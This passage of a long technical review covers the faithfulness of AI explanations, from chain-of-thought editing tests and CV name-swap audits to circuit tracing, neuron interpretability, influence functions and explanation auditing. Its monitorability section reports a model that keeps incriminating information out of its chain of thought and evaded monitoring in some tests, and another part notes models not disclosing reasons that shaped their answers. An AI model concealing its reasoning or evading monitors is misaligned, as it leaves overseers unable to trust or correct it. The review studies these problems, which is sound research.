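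Rastogi also found an error in his own software. Llama's replies often gave the chosen option and then gave reasons for rejecting another, and the software sometimes recorded the rejected option as the choice. This affected 17.1% of the replies he could check. Without the correction, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### Putting words in the chain of thought

If a chain of thought affects the answer, changing its text should change the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of their 50 questions had one item, such as Einstein, that appeared in over 99% of lists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave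 a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Model gave the inserted reason: extreme | Model gave the inserted reason: plausible |
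|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The chain of thought clearly affected the answer, but the later explanations were much less reliable. Models often gave reasons unrelated to the inserted text, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

The disclosure rates for plausible reasons may be too low, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question for every list, including those that still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56% of its lists when the reason was plausible. If all of its disclosures came from those lists, its disclosure rate among them would be 63% rather than 35%. The same adjustment raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so it still rarely disclosed those. Hao and colleagues describe the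 models as refusing to disclose the influence, but these rates can't establish that the models withheld it intentionally.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested models on tasks that included mathematics, code and legal questions by inserting flawed arguments. They counted an output as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer, and if the reasoning, explanation and answer agreed or the model pointed out why they didn't. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the parts disagreed. A model that ignored the flawed argument without saying so and gave the right answer would fail this test. That failure leaves a gap in the written record, but it is less worrying than a hidden prejudice.

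### Reasons that frontier models give

Outsiders usually can't edit the reasoning of the most capable commercial models, but they can change the prompt and read the stated reasons. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would check safety evidence before launching a product, such as a medical system. The models earned 100 points for a successful launch, lost 150 for a failure after launch, and usually lost points for checking. They explained each decision in a few sentences.

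Tafveez changed one thing in each case where a model had skipped the check, then recorded whether the model now did the check and whether its new explanation mentioned the change.

| Change | Decisions that switched | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more serious | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| The evidence may be in a named report instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
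| The probability of a problem rises to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% (Sonnet 4.6) |

The models' stated reasons usually included the cost and the seriousness of the problem, which strongly affected their decisions. The reasons included the named report much less often, although it changed about half or more of the selected decisions. Sonnet 4.6's reasons nearly always included the higher probability, which changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

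The explanations' omission of the report is better evidence of a flaw than their mention of the probability. An explanation can mention a probability only to say that the cost outweighs it, which would be accurate even if the decision stayed the same when the probability changed. But switching to a named report also required Tafveez to reword how the prompt described the probability and seriousness, which weakens the report result. He also picked cases in which each change seemed likely to matter, so the percentages show that these changes can affect the models but don't measure how often they do.

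### Names on a CV

Employers and regulators particularly want to know when a model's stated reasons for a hiring decision omit a cause. They can test for this by giving the model two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name, with the names chosen to suggest different races or sexes. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, and the stated reason for the rejection is "limited experience", that reason can't explain the difference, because both CVs list the same experience.

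Results from such tests vary with the model and the year. *FAIRE* (2025) had language models score CVs individually and rank them in groups of five, and found noticeable differences when the racial and gender cues changed. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared 12 models on 40 job descriptions and found that racial and gender bias was largely reduced in recent models, but bias related to educational background persisted.

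*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of these audits, tested 14 models for racial bias using 24,024 pairs of applications per model. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured names associated with White applicants, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured names associated with Black applicants tended to favour women's names. An employer relying on an audit of an older model could therefore be wrong even about which group the current model favours.

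These comparisons measure the effect of a name on the outcome. To find out whether the model's stated reasons reveal that effect, an auditor also has to save the reasons for both CVs and check them for any mention of the name, race or sex. In *LIBERTy*, race was among the largest influences on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, but a rating alone can't show whether the model's stated reasons would have mentioned race.

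The auditor should look at many pairs before drawing a conclusion about any one applicant. If a model that picks its words partly at random accepts an applicant 70% of the time, two runs on exactly the same CV will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A single switch after a change of name is therefore very weak evidence that the name mattered. Rastogi turned off the randomness and asked 1,264 unedited questions again, and none of the answers changed. If an employer runs its model with the randomness on, the auditor has to compare acceptance rates over many runs.

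### Which cases enter the score

Some researchers test a chain of thought only on questions that the model answered correctly. This can make the model look more faithful than it is, although it may also exclude confused reasoning that is hard to interpret.

Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic problems and we edit a number in its reasoning for each one. A model that uses its reasoning should change its answer to match. It does so for 54 of the 60 problems it originally got right and for 16 of the 40 it got wrong. The score is 90% on the correct answers but only 70% overall. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that the gap always equals

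Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the model responds properly to the edit and C is 1 if its original answer was correct. In the example, the covariance is 0.54 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.12, and dividing by 0.60 gives the gap of 0.20.

One possible cause is difficulty. Hard problems can lead to both wrong answers and poor responses to edits, so keeping only correct answers removes many of the cases in which the model does badly. Shortcuts can also distort the score, because a model can get an answer right without following its reasoning, for example by remembering the answer, and keeping only correct answers changes the proportion of such cases.

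Pan and Pan tested four models on arithmetic problems, where software could calculate the right answer after each edit. All four scored higher on the problems they had answered correctly. For GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 percentage points over 1,000 problems, and differences in the number of editable operations accounted for 43% of it. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case when possible. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can calculate what the answer should become after an edit, so they ask researchers to at least report which cases they kept.

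Selecting cases is sometimes justified. Anthropic's hint study kept only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, because in the others the model had no influence to report. The rate at which models mentioned the hint therefore covers a different set of cases from a rate over all questions, and a ranking of models shouldn't mix the two.

The score also depends on who or what judges the reasons. Gema and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt. When they repeated the judging with GPT-5.6-Luna, their main findings held, but every model scored higher and some changed rank.

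### Steps that nobody would miss

Another test is to delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time and check whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied it to 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer between 74% and 88% of the time on five of six tasks. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions, and GPT-5.4's only 0.1% of the time on judging whether film reviews were positive. They call reasoning decorative when deleting a sentence rarely changes the answer.

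A low score doesn't show that the stated reasons are false, because several sentences may each be enough to produce the same answer. For example, a review might call a film slow, dull and badly acted. Basu and Chakraborty tested reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. On these reviews, deletions changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time for three models that had mostly scored low elsewhere.

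Their own results for Kimi-K2.5 show that the measure can mislead. On school mathematics problems, the model got 2% right when told to answer directly and 96% when it could write out its reasoning, so it needed the reasoning. Yet deleting any one step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

### An incomplete record can still be useful

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless someone has checked it. They require a faithful explanation to name all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer. A model may, for example, calculate one side of a triangle as 16 but then use the correct length, 13, to work out the perimeter, so that its answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. Readers may also be unable to detect the problem from the text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang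 and colleagues (2026) studied five small models and found that concepts that affected the answer inside the model didn't always appear in the written reasoning.

Many researchers still treat a model's chain of thought as an account of how it reached its decision. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

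Others defend written reasoning as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it alongside other safety methods, but warns that developers could easily lose the opportunity to do so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors do far better when they read the reasoning than when they see only a model's actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

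The two positions mostly concern different uses. A monitor that catches more misconduct is worth having even if it misses some, and Barez and colleagues support using chains of thought for monitoring. An applicant like Amara needs the stated reason for her rejection to be correct. If her name appears in the reasoning as the reason for the rejection, the employer should investigate at once. If it doesn't appear, the employer learns very little, because models have often left out factors that changed their answers. To rule out an effect of her name, the employer has to change the name and run the model again.

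A model's chain of thought may be becoming less useful even for monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It evaded monitoring in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from such tests, and that the model violates safety restrictions less often overall.

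Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic report some tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, but use different methods. Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports. None of the three publishes a full set, which would include three kinds of test:

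- Hints, to find reasons that the model made up to fit its answer.
- Edits to the reasoning, to find text that doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer.
- Rewording, to find information hidden in the exact choice of words. If a paraphrase with the same meaning lowers the model's accuracy, the original wording was doing something that a reader couldn't see.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give the raw reasoning to qualified outsiders so that those outsiders can run these tests themselves. Developers have reason to hesitate because competitors could train models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Without access, an outsider can still test whether changing the name on a CV changes the decision, but can't check whether the reasoning mentioned the name.

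## Can an output be traced to a model's internal parts or its training data?

Engineers with full access to a language model can change its internal activity or its training data and see whether the output changes, so they don't have to rely on the explanations it generates. For a large model, though, they have to approximate what its internal numbers mean and what retraining would do.

### Copying a value from one run to another

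A language model splits its input into words and word fragments, called tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates the lists in a series of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each position. The numbers these parts produce for a given input are called activations.

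Suppose a hiring model gives Amara's CV a 40% chance of acceptance, and a 70% chance when we change her name to Emily. Activation patching can show which parts of the model carry the effect of the name:

1. Run the model on the CV with Emily's name and save every activation.
2. Run it on the CV with Amara's name and record the output, 40%.
3. Run it on Amara's version again, but replace the activation of one attention head with the value saved from Emily's run. Let the later layers continue from there.
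4. Compare the outputs. If the chance of acceptance rises to 61%, the patch has restored 21 of the 30 missing points, or 70% of the difference.

The engineers then repeat steps 3 and 4 for other heads and blocks. Both CVs are ordinary inputs, so patching avoids the scrambled images and impossible applicants that make some other tests unreliable. But mixing two runs can still put the later layers into a state that no real CV would produce.

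The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose two heads both carry the name, and either is enough to lower the output. Patching Emily's value into one head of Amara's run changes nothing, because the other head still carries "Amara". Patching Amara's value into one head of Emily's run lowers the output by the full amount. An engineer who tried only the first direction would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

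To find parts that work together, researchers patch several at once. A circuit is a set of parts that produces a behaviour, along with the connections between them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searches for the smallest set whose replacement reliably changes the result. One of its tests uses sentences like "After Priya and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", which the model should complete with "Priya". For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the researchers tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads. Even for this small model, trying every subset of all 144 heads would be impossible, because there are more than 10⁴³ of them.

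Whole heads and blocks are also too coarse for many purposes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for unrelated tasks and found that they consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons. If a block matters for almost every task, finding that it matters for hiring decisions explains little about those decisions.

### A readable stand-in for a deployed model

Single neurons are much finer units, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic researchers addressed this by building a stand-in model with more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

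The stand-in keeps the original's attention heads but replaces its blocks of neurons with a much larger set of artificial units, 30 million for Haiku. Training adjusts the units to minimise

(error in reproducing the blocks' outputs)² + λ × (penalty for active units)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise activity. The penalty keeps nearly all the units switched off at any moment. On average, 235 were active for each token in Haiku's stand-in. Researchers label a unit by reading passages that activate it, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Ameisen and colleagues call the units "features", though they are internal parts and not inputs like income.

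The imitation is far from perfect. The reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer research model. The research model's stand-in had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts for which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the stand-in would probably do better on ordinary text, where many words are easy to predict.

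#### Error terms

To explain one output, the researchers adjust the stand-in for that prompt. They add a fixed error term wherever it differs from Haiku, to make up the difference, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, at the values from Haiku's run. The adjusted stand-in then gives exactly the same output as Haiku.

This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose a block in the original outputs 10 and the units reproduce only 8. The error term adds the missing 2. If we switch off a unit that contributed 3, the stand-in outputs 7. The original might output 7 or 9 after the corresponding change, and we can find out only by making that change in the original.

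#### From Dallas to Austin

Each prompt produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's weight is the activity of its source unit multiplied by the connection strength. With attention fixed, the weights of the arrows into a unit add up to its total input, so the method doesn't need to average over orderings as Shapley values do. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar units by hand.

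When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. They checked the two-step path by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself:

| Change inside Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" units | "Texas" units weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
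| Suppress the "capital" units | "Say a capital" units weaken, but "Texas" units hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" units | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California", using units found on a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last row is strong evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step for the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. It is weaker evidence of how much each path contributed to the original answer. To change outputs, the researchers often had to push units to a negative multiple of their normal activity, a much larger change than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and chose the one with the largest effect.

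Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is automatic as well. With attention fixed, suppressing a unit will almost always have the predicted effect on the units it feeds directly. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the output. For example, when Haiku added 36 and 59, one path handled the approximate size of the answer and another handled its last digit. Suppressing the units for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the units for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

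In a broader check across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one unit's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first unit off. When they disturbed the research model and its stand-in in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. The graphs are therefore better for suggesting which units matter than for predicting what a change will do many layers later.

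#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so another team might get a different figure. Understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work.

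Some of the method's failures have known causes. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to units that respond to the letter B after a correct option, but not to what identified 1945 as correct. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. If a hiring model chooses between Amara and Ben by comparing two passages of text, its crucial step might well happen there too, and the graph would miss it.

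In another case, Haiku refused a garbled request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive units by default, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off the units that would have made it decline.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that let outsiders make attribution graphs for models whose internals are public. An employer that can only send prompts to a commercial model can't make these graphs for it.

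### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even if a graph is complete and every experiment confirms it, other explanations could pass the same experiments. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

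A network can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. When Méloux and colleagues started from the network, they found many smaller circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the neurons in any one circuit computed. When they started from candidate algorithms, they found that both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in several different places.

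To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If they change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, the outputs should agree. They call this relation causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists between any neural network and any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly speaking, a complex enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

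Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can't do much computation. But then their conclusions depend on the network storing information linearly. If it doesn't, they may reject the algorithm it uses, much as an analyst with the wrong causal graph gives Daniel the wrong advice.

Interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which attribution methods, and even causal analyses, did this for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative. At a minimum, someone who claims to have found the circuit for a hiring decision should run the same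 search on an untrained copy of the model.

#### Does it matter if the circuit isn't unique?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response to their own result, requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or allow people to control it. That is enough for some purposes. If two circuits both predict that the name on a CV will lower the score, an employer can act on either. But if an engineer disables one circuit to remove the effect, the other may still produce it.

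*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits found with different inputs can contain different parts but implement the same computation. When they do, researchers who compare only the parts will overstate the disagreement. This could account for many conflicting circuits in language models, but not for those in the tiny networks, where the algorithms differed too.

A developer who has found a circuit in one version of a model has to look again after retraining, because the new version may not use the same circuit even if it behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined 30 small networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest circuit with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

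Replacing the Texas units with the California units made Haiku answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt. That result holds despite all of these objections, whatever other circuits exist. The objections apply to the larger claim that the graph shows the way Haiku finds capitals.

### The return to single neurons

If researchers could read a model's own neurons, they wouldn't need a stand-in model with error terms. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they mostly can, and that the field misread the early evidence against this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis.

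Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output, not only what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Bible. In both cases it promoted the output "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still follow the computation.

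Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. They also traced a model's steps from a city to its state to the state's capital through small groups of neurons. Preserving everything a model does takes far more neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

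That figure comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, too many for a person to read in a graph. The two sets of results are compatible, since most of those neurons may be irrelevant to the output in question, but someone still has to find the hundred that are relevant.

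Circuits made of neurons aren't unique either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that they were specific to a task, unlike circuits made of whole blocks, but differed between examples of the same task. An explanation of Amara's rejection might therefore not apply to the next applicant's.

Neurons may still be useful in an investigation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models to present-day safety work, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a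 similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### What if one example had been left out?

A model's neurons do what they do because of its training data. For a training example z, the effect we want is

change(z) = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on everything)

where f is the output we are explaining. At Maria's second lender, 260 past borrowers had taken a cash advance and 170 of them had defaulted, so the model gave Maria a risk of 170/260, or 65.4%. Without one of the borrowers who defaulted, it would have given her 169/259, or 65.3%. The lender refuses anyone above 30%, so no single loan made a difference to the decision. To get Maria approved, we would have to delete 132 of the 170 defaults.

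Retraining this model takes no time at all, but retraining a language model once for each document is out of the question. Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the change from a single trained model. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training chooses the parameters θ, the model's adjustable numbers, that minimise the average error over n examples. At the minimum, the slope of the average error is zero.
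2. Removing z takes away its share of the average. If g is the slope of the error on z, the remaining slope at the old parameters is −g/n, so they are no longer at the minimum.
3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the slope by about HΔ, where H is the curvature of the average error (a table of its second derivatives). To bring the slope back to zero, we need HΔ = g/n, so Δ = H⁻¹g/n.
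4. The output changes by its own slope, ∇f, multiplied by Δ.

Together, these give

change(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

For Maria, θ is the predicted risk for people who took an advance. Let the error on each loan be ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Then H and ∇f are both 1, and for a default, g = 0.654 − 1 = −0.346. The estimated change is −0.346/260 = −0.00133, and the true change is −0.00134.

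The formula is much less accurate for a large group of loans. Adding up its estimates for deleting 132 defaults predicts that Maria's risk would fall to 47.8%, still a refusal, but it would actually fall to 29.7%. The formula underestimates the drop because it ignores that each deletion makes the remaining loans count for more.

#### Where the assumptions fail

Maria's lender has one parameter to estimate and a single best value for it. Large networks break most of the assumptions in the derivation:

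- Developers usually stop training before the error reaches a minimum, so the slope in step 1 isn't zero.
- The error surface is flat or curves downwards in many directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers add a constant to it, and the answer can depend on the constant they choose.
- H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers replace it with something much simpler.
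- Networks have many possible end points. Retraining on the same data in a different order gives a somewhat different model even if nobody removes anything.

The last problem also makes the answer hard to check. Suppose the random choices in training make an output vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and removing one document shifts it by 0.01 points. Measuring that shift to within about half its size would require roughly 320,000 training runs with the document and another 320,000 without it.

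Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression, and had a correlation of 0.86 with it for a small image network. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* For neural networks, the formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit z less well while keeping its other predictions nearly unchanged. That is a meaningful intervention, but it differs from never having trained on z.

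#### Retraining on random subsets

Because the effect of one training example is hard to measure, researchers usually test attribution methods on large groups of examples. They train many models, each on a random subset of the data, often half of it, and record each model's output. They then predict each output by summing the attributions of the examples in that subset, and score the method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues used this test in *TRAK* (2023) and called this correlation the linear datamodeling score.

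Suppose a method gives loans A, B, C and D attributions of 4, 2, 1 and −3 points of predicted risk, and we retrain on every pair:

| Loans kept | Predicted total | Actual risk after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 61% |
| A and C | 5 | 64% |
| B and C | 3 | 55% |
| A and D | 1 | 57% |
| B and D | −1 | 50% |
| C and D | −2 | 48% |

The predicted order is right except for two swaps between neighbours, which gives a score of 0.89. A perfect order would score 1 and random guessing about 0. The score measures only the order, so a method could get 1 while predicting changes ten times too large. It also averages over random groups, so it only weakly tests the claim people usually care about, that one particular document was responsible.

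#### Accuracy and cost for language models

Until recently, most methods practical for large networks made predictions that correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) achieved nearly perfect correlation when they removed small groups of training examples. Their tests included fine-tuning a language model with two billion parameters, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They worked backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how the weight of each example affected the final output, rather than assuming that training had reached a minimum.

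These methods keep the order of the data and the other random choices fixed, so the answer applies to that training run and not to an average one. This is arguably what someone asking about a particular deployed model needs to know. However, each output needs its own pass back through the whole of training, which takes a few times as much compute as the training run itself. That could be practical for a company examining a disputed decision by a small fine-tuned model, but hardly for the original training of a large one.

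At that scale, researchers still use rougher estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, as it was over Maria's 170 defaults, rather than concentrated in a few memorised ones. A document's estimated influence also dropped almost to zero if its key phrases appeared in the reverse order of the prompt and answer. Researchers could not confirm these estimates by retraining, because they would have to retrain such a large model thousands of times.

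Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all the training text, more than 160 billion tokens, of a model with eight billion parameters. The slope g for one passage has one entry per model parameter and would take about 16 gigabytes to store at two bytes per entry, so they compressed it heavily. To check their method with less compute than retraining would need, they trained the finished model a little more on the passages the method had picked and measured whether the model became more likely to give the correct fact.

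By that measure, their method found more influential passages than the alternatives did. But an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some of the influential passages only trained the model on the kind of answer required or gave it more exposure to a name. So if a model makes a false claim about someone, the article containing the claim may not be the text that most influenced the output, and deleting the article might not stop the model from repeating the claim.

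## Can an auditor verify an explanation without opening the model?

Companies rarely let outsiders patch a model's activations or search its training data, so an outside auditor more often has to judge explanations by comparing them with the model's decisions. The provider controls both the model and the software that explains it, so it can produce misleading explanations, as Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof*. Who picks the cases to compare largely determines what the auditor can establish.

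### Comparing explanations with past decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who gets the features, the model's decision and an explanation for each of n randomly drawn people. The auditor could be a regulator with a lender's files, or a group of applicants who pool their letters.

Each explanation consists of a region and a simple rule that supposedly holds in it, much like the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose. For example, a lender might say that its model refuses everyone under 26 with less than 100 marks in savings. Some methods state the region outright. Others, such as LIME, imply one, because their formula is meant to hold only near the applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define three quantities:

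- **Local loss** = P(the rule and the model disagree | the person is in the region). If the model approves 8% of people under 26 with less than 100 marks, the local loss is 8%.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. This is what the auditor wants to estimate.
- **Locality**, λ, is the probability that a random person falls in a given explanation's region, taken for the smallest region.

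If each region holds 1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 people includes only about ten from any one region. To measure a local loss of 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the auditor needs about 100 people from the region, which takes a sample of about 10,000. In general, getting k people from a region that holds a fraction λ of applicants takes a sample of about k/λ people.

Pooling a little evidence from many regions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the auditor has one test case per region, and the rules are wrong for 20% of these cases. Every rule might be wrong 20% of the time, or a fifth of the rules might always be wrong and the rest always right. If an explanation fails when its rule is wrong more than 10% of the time, all the explanations fail in the first scenario but only a fifth fail in the second. Two cases per region would distinguish these scenarios, but Bhattacharjee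 and von Luxburg construct harder ones that even several cases per region can't distinguish.

They use this to prove a lower bound. Let ε₁ be the relative error the auditor will accept in the threshold, ε₂ the error they will accept in the estimated share, and ε the larger of the two. Take any auditing method and any population in which at least one feature varies continuously. For small tolerances, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if

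n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also describe a method that succeeds with high probability, for any model, with about

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

people, ignoring logarithms. It splits the sample in two, checks the explanations given to one part against the decisions in the other, and skips any explanation whose region contains too few test cases. When ε is small, both formulas grow roughly as 1/λ, so regions a tenth as likely need about ten times as much data.

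Because λ describes the smallest region, it can make an audit look harder than it is. If one region is tiny and the rest are large, the auditor can skip the tiny one with little loss. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure that accounts for overlap between regions, for explanations whose rule is a single decision, such as "refuse". The amount of data needed depends on the largest number of people one could pick without any of them falling in another's region. If the regions overlap heavily, that number is small and each decision helps to test many explanations.

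### Regions that shrink as features are added

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an artificial population to show how small the regions can get. With two features, the population forms three closely spaced concentric rings, with a third of the people on each. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer rings and refuses everyone on the middle one. To explain a decision about someone on the outer ring, the provider gives a circular region containing that person, along with a straight line meant to separate approvals from refusals within it. If the region is large, the line misclassifies many people because the rings curve away from it, but in a small enough region the rings are almost straight and a line can run between them.

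With more features, the rings become spheres, and a small region contains a much smaller share of the people. If a small patch shrinks to a third of its width, it still contains about a third of its people on a ring, a ninth on an ordinary sphere, and 1/3^(d−1) with d features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, with five or more features, any explanation of this type for someone on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 1/3^(d−1) of the population.

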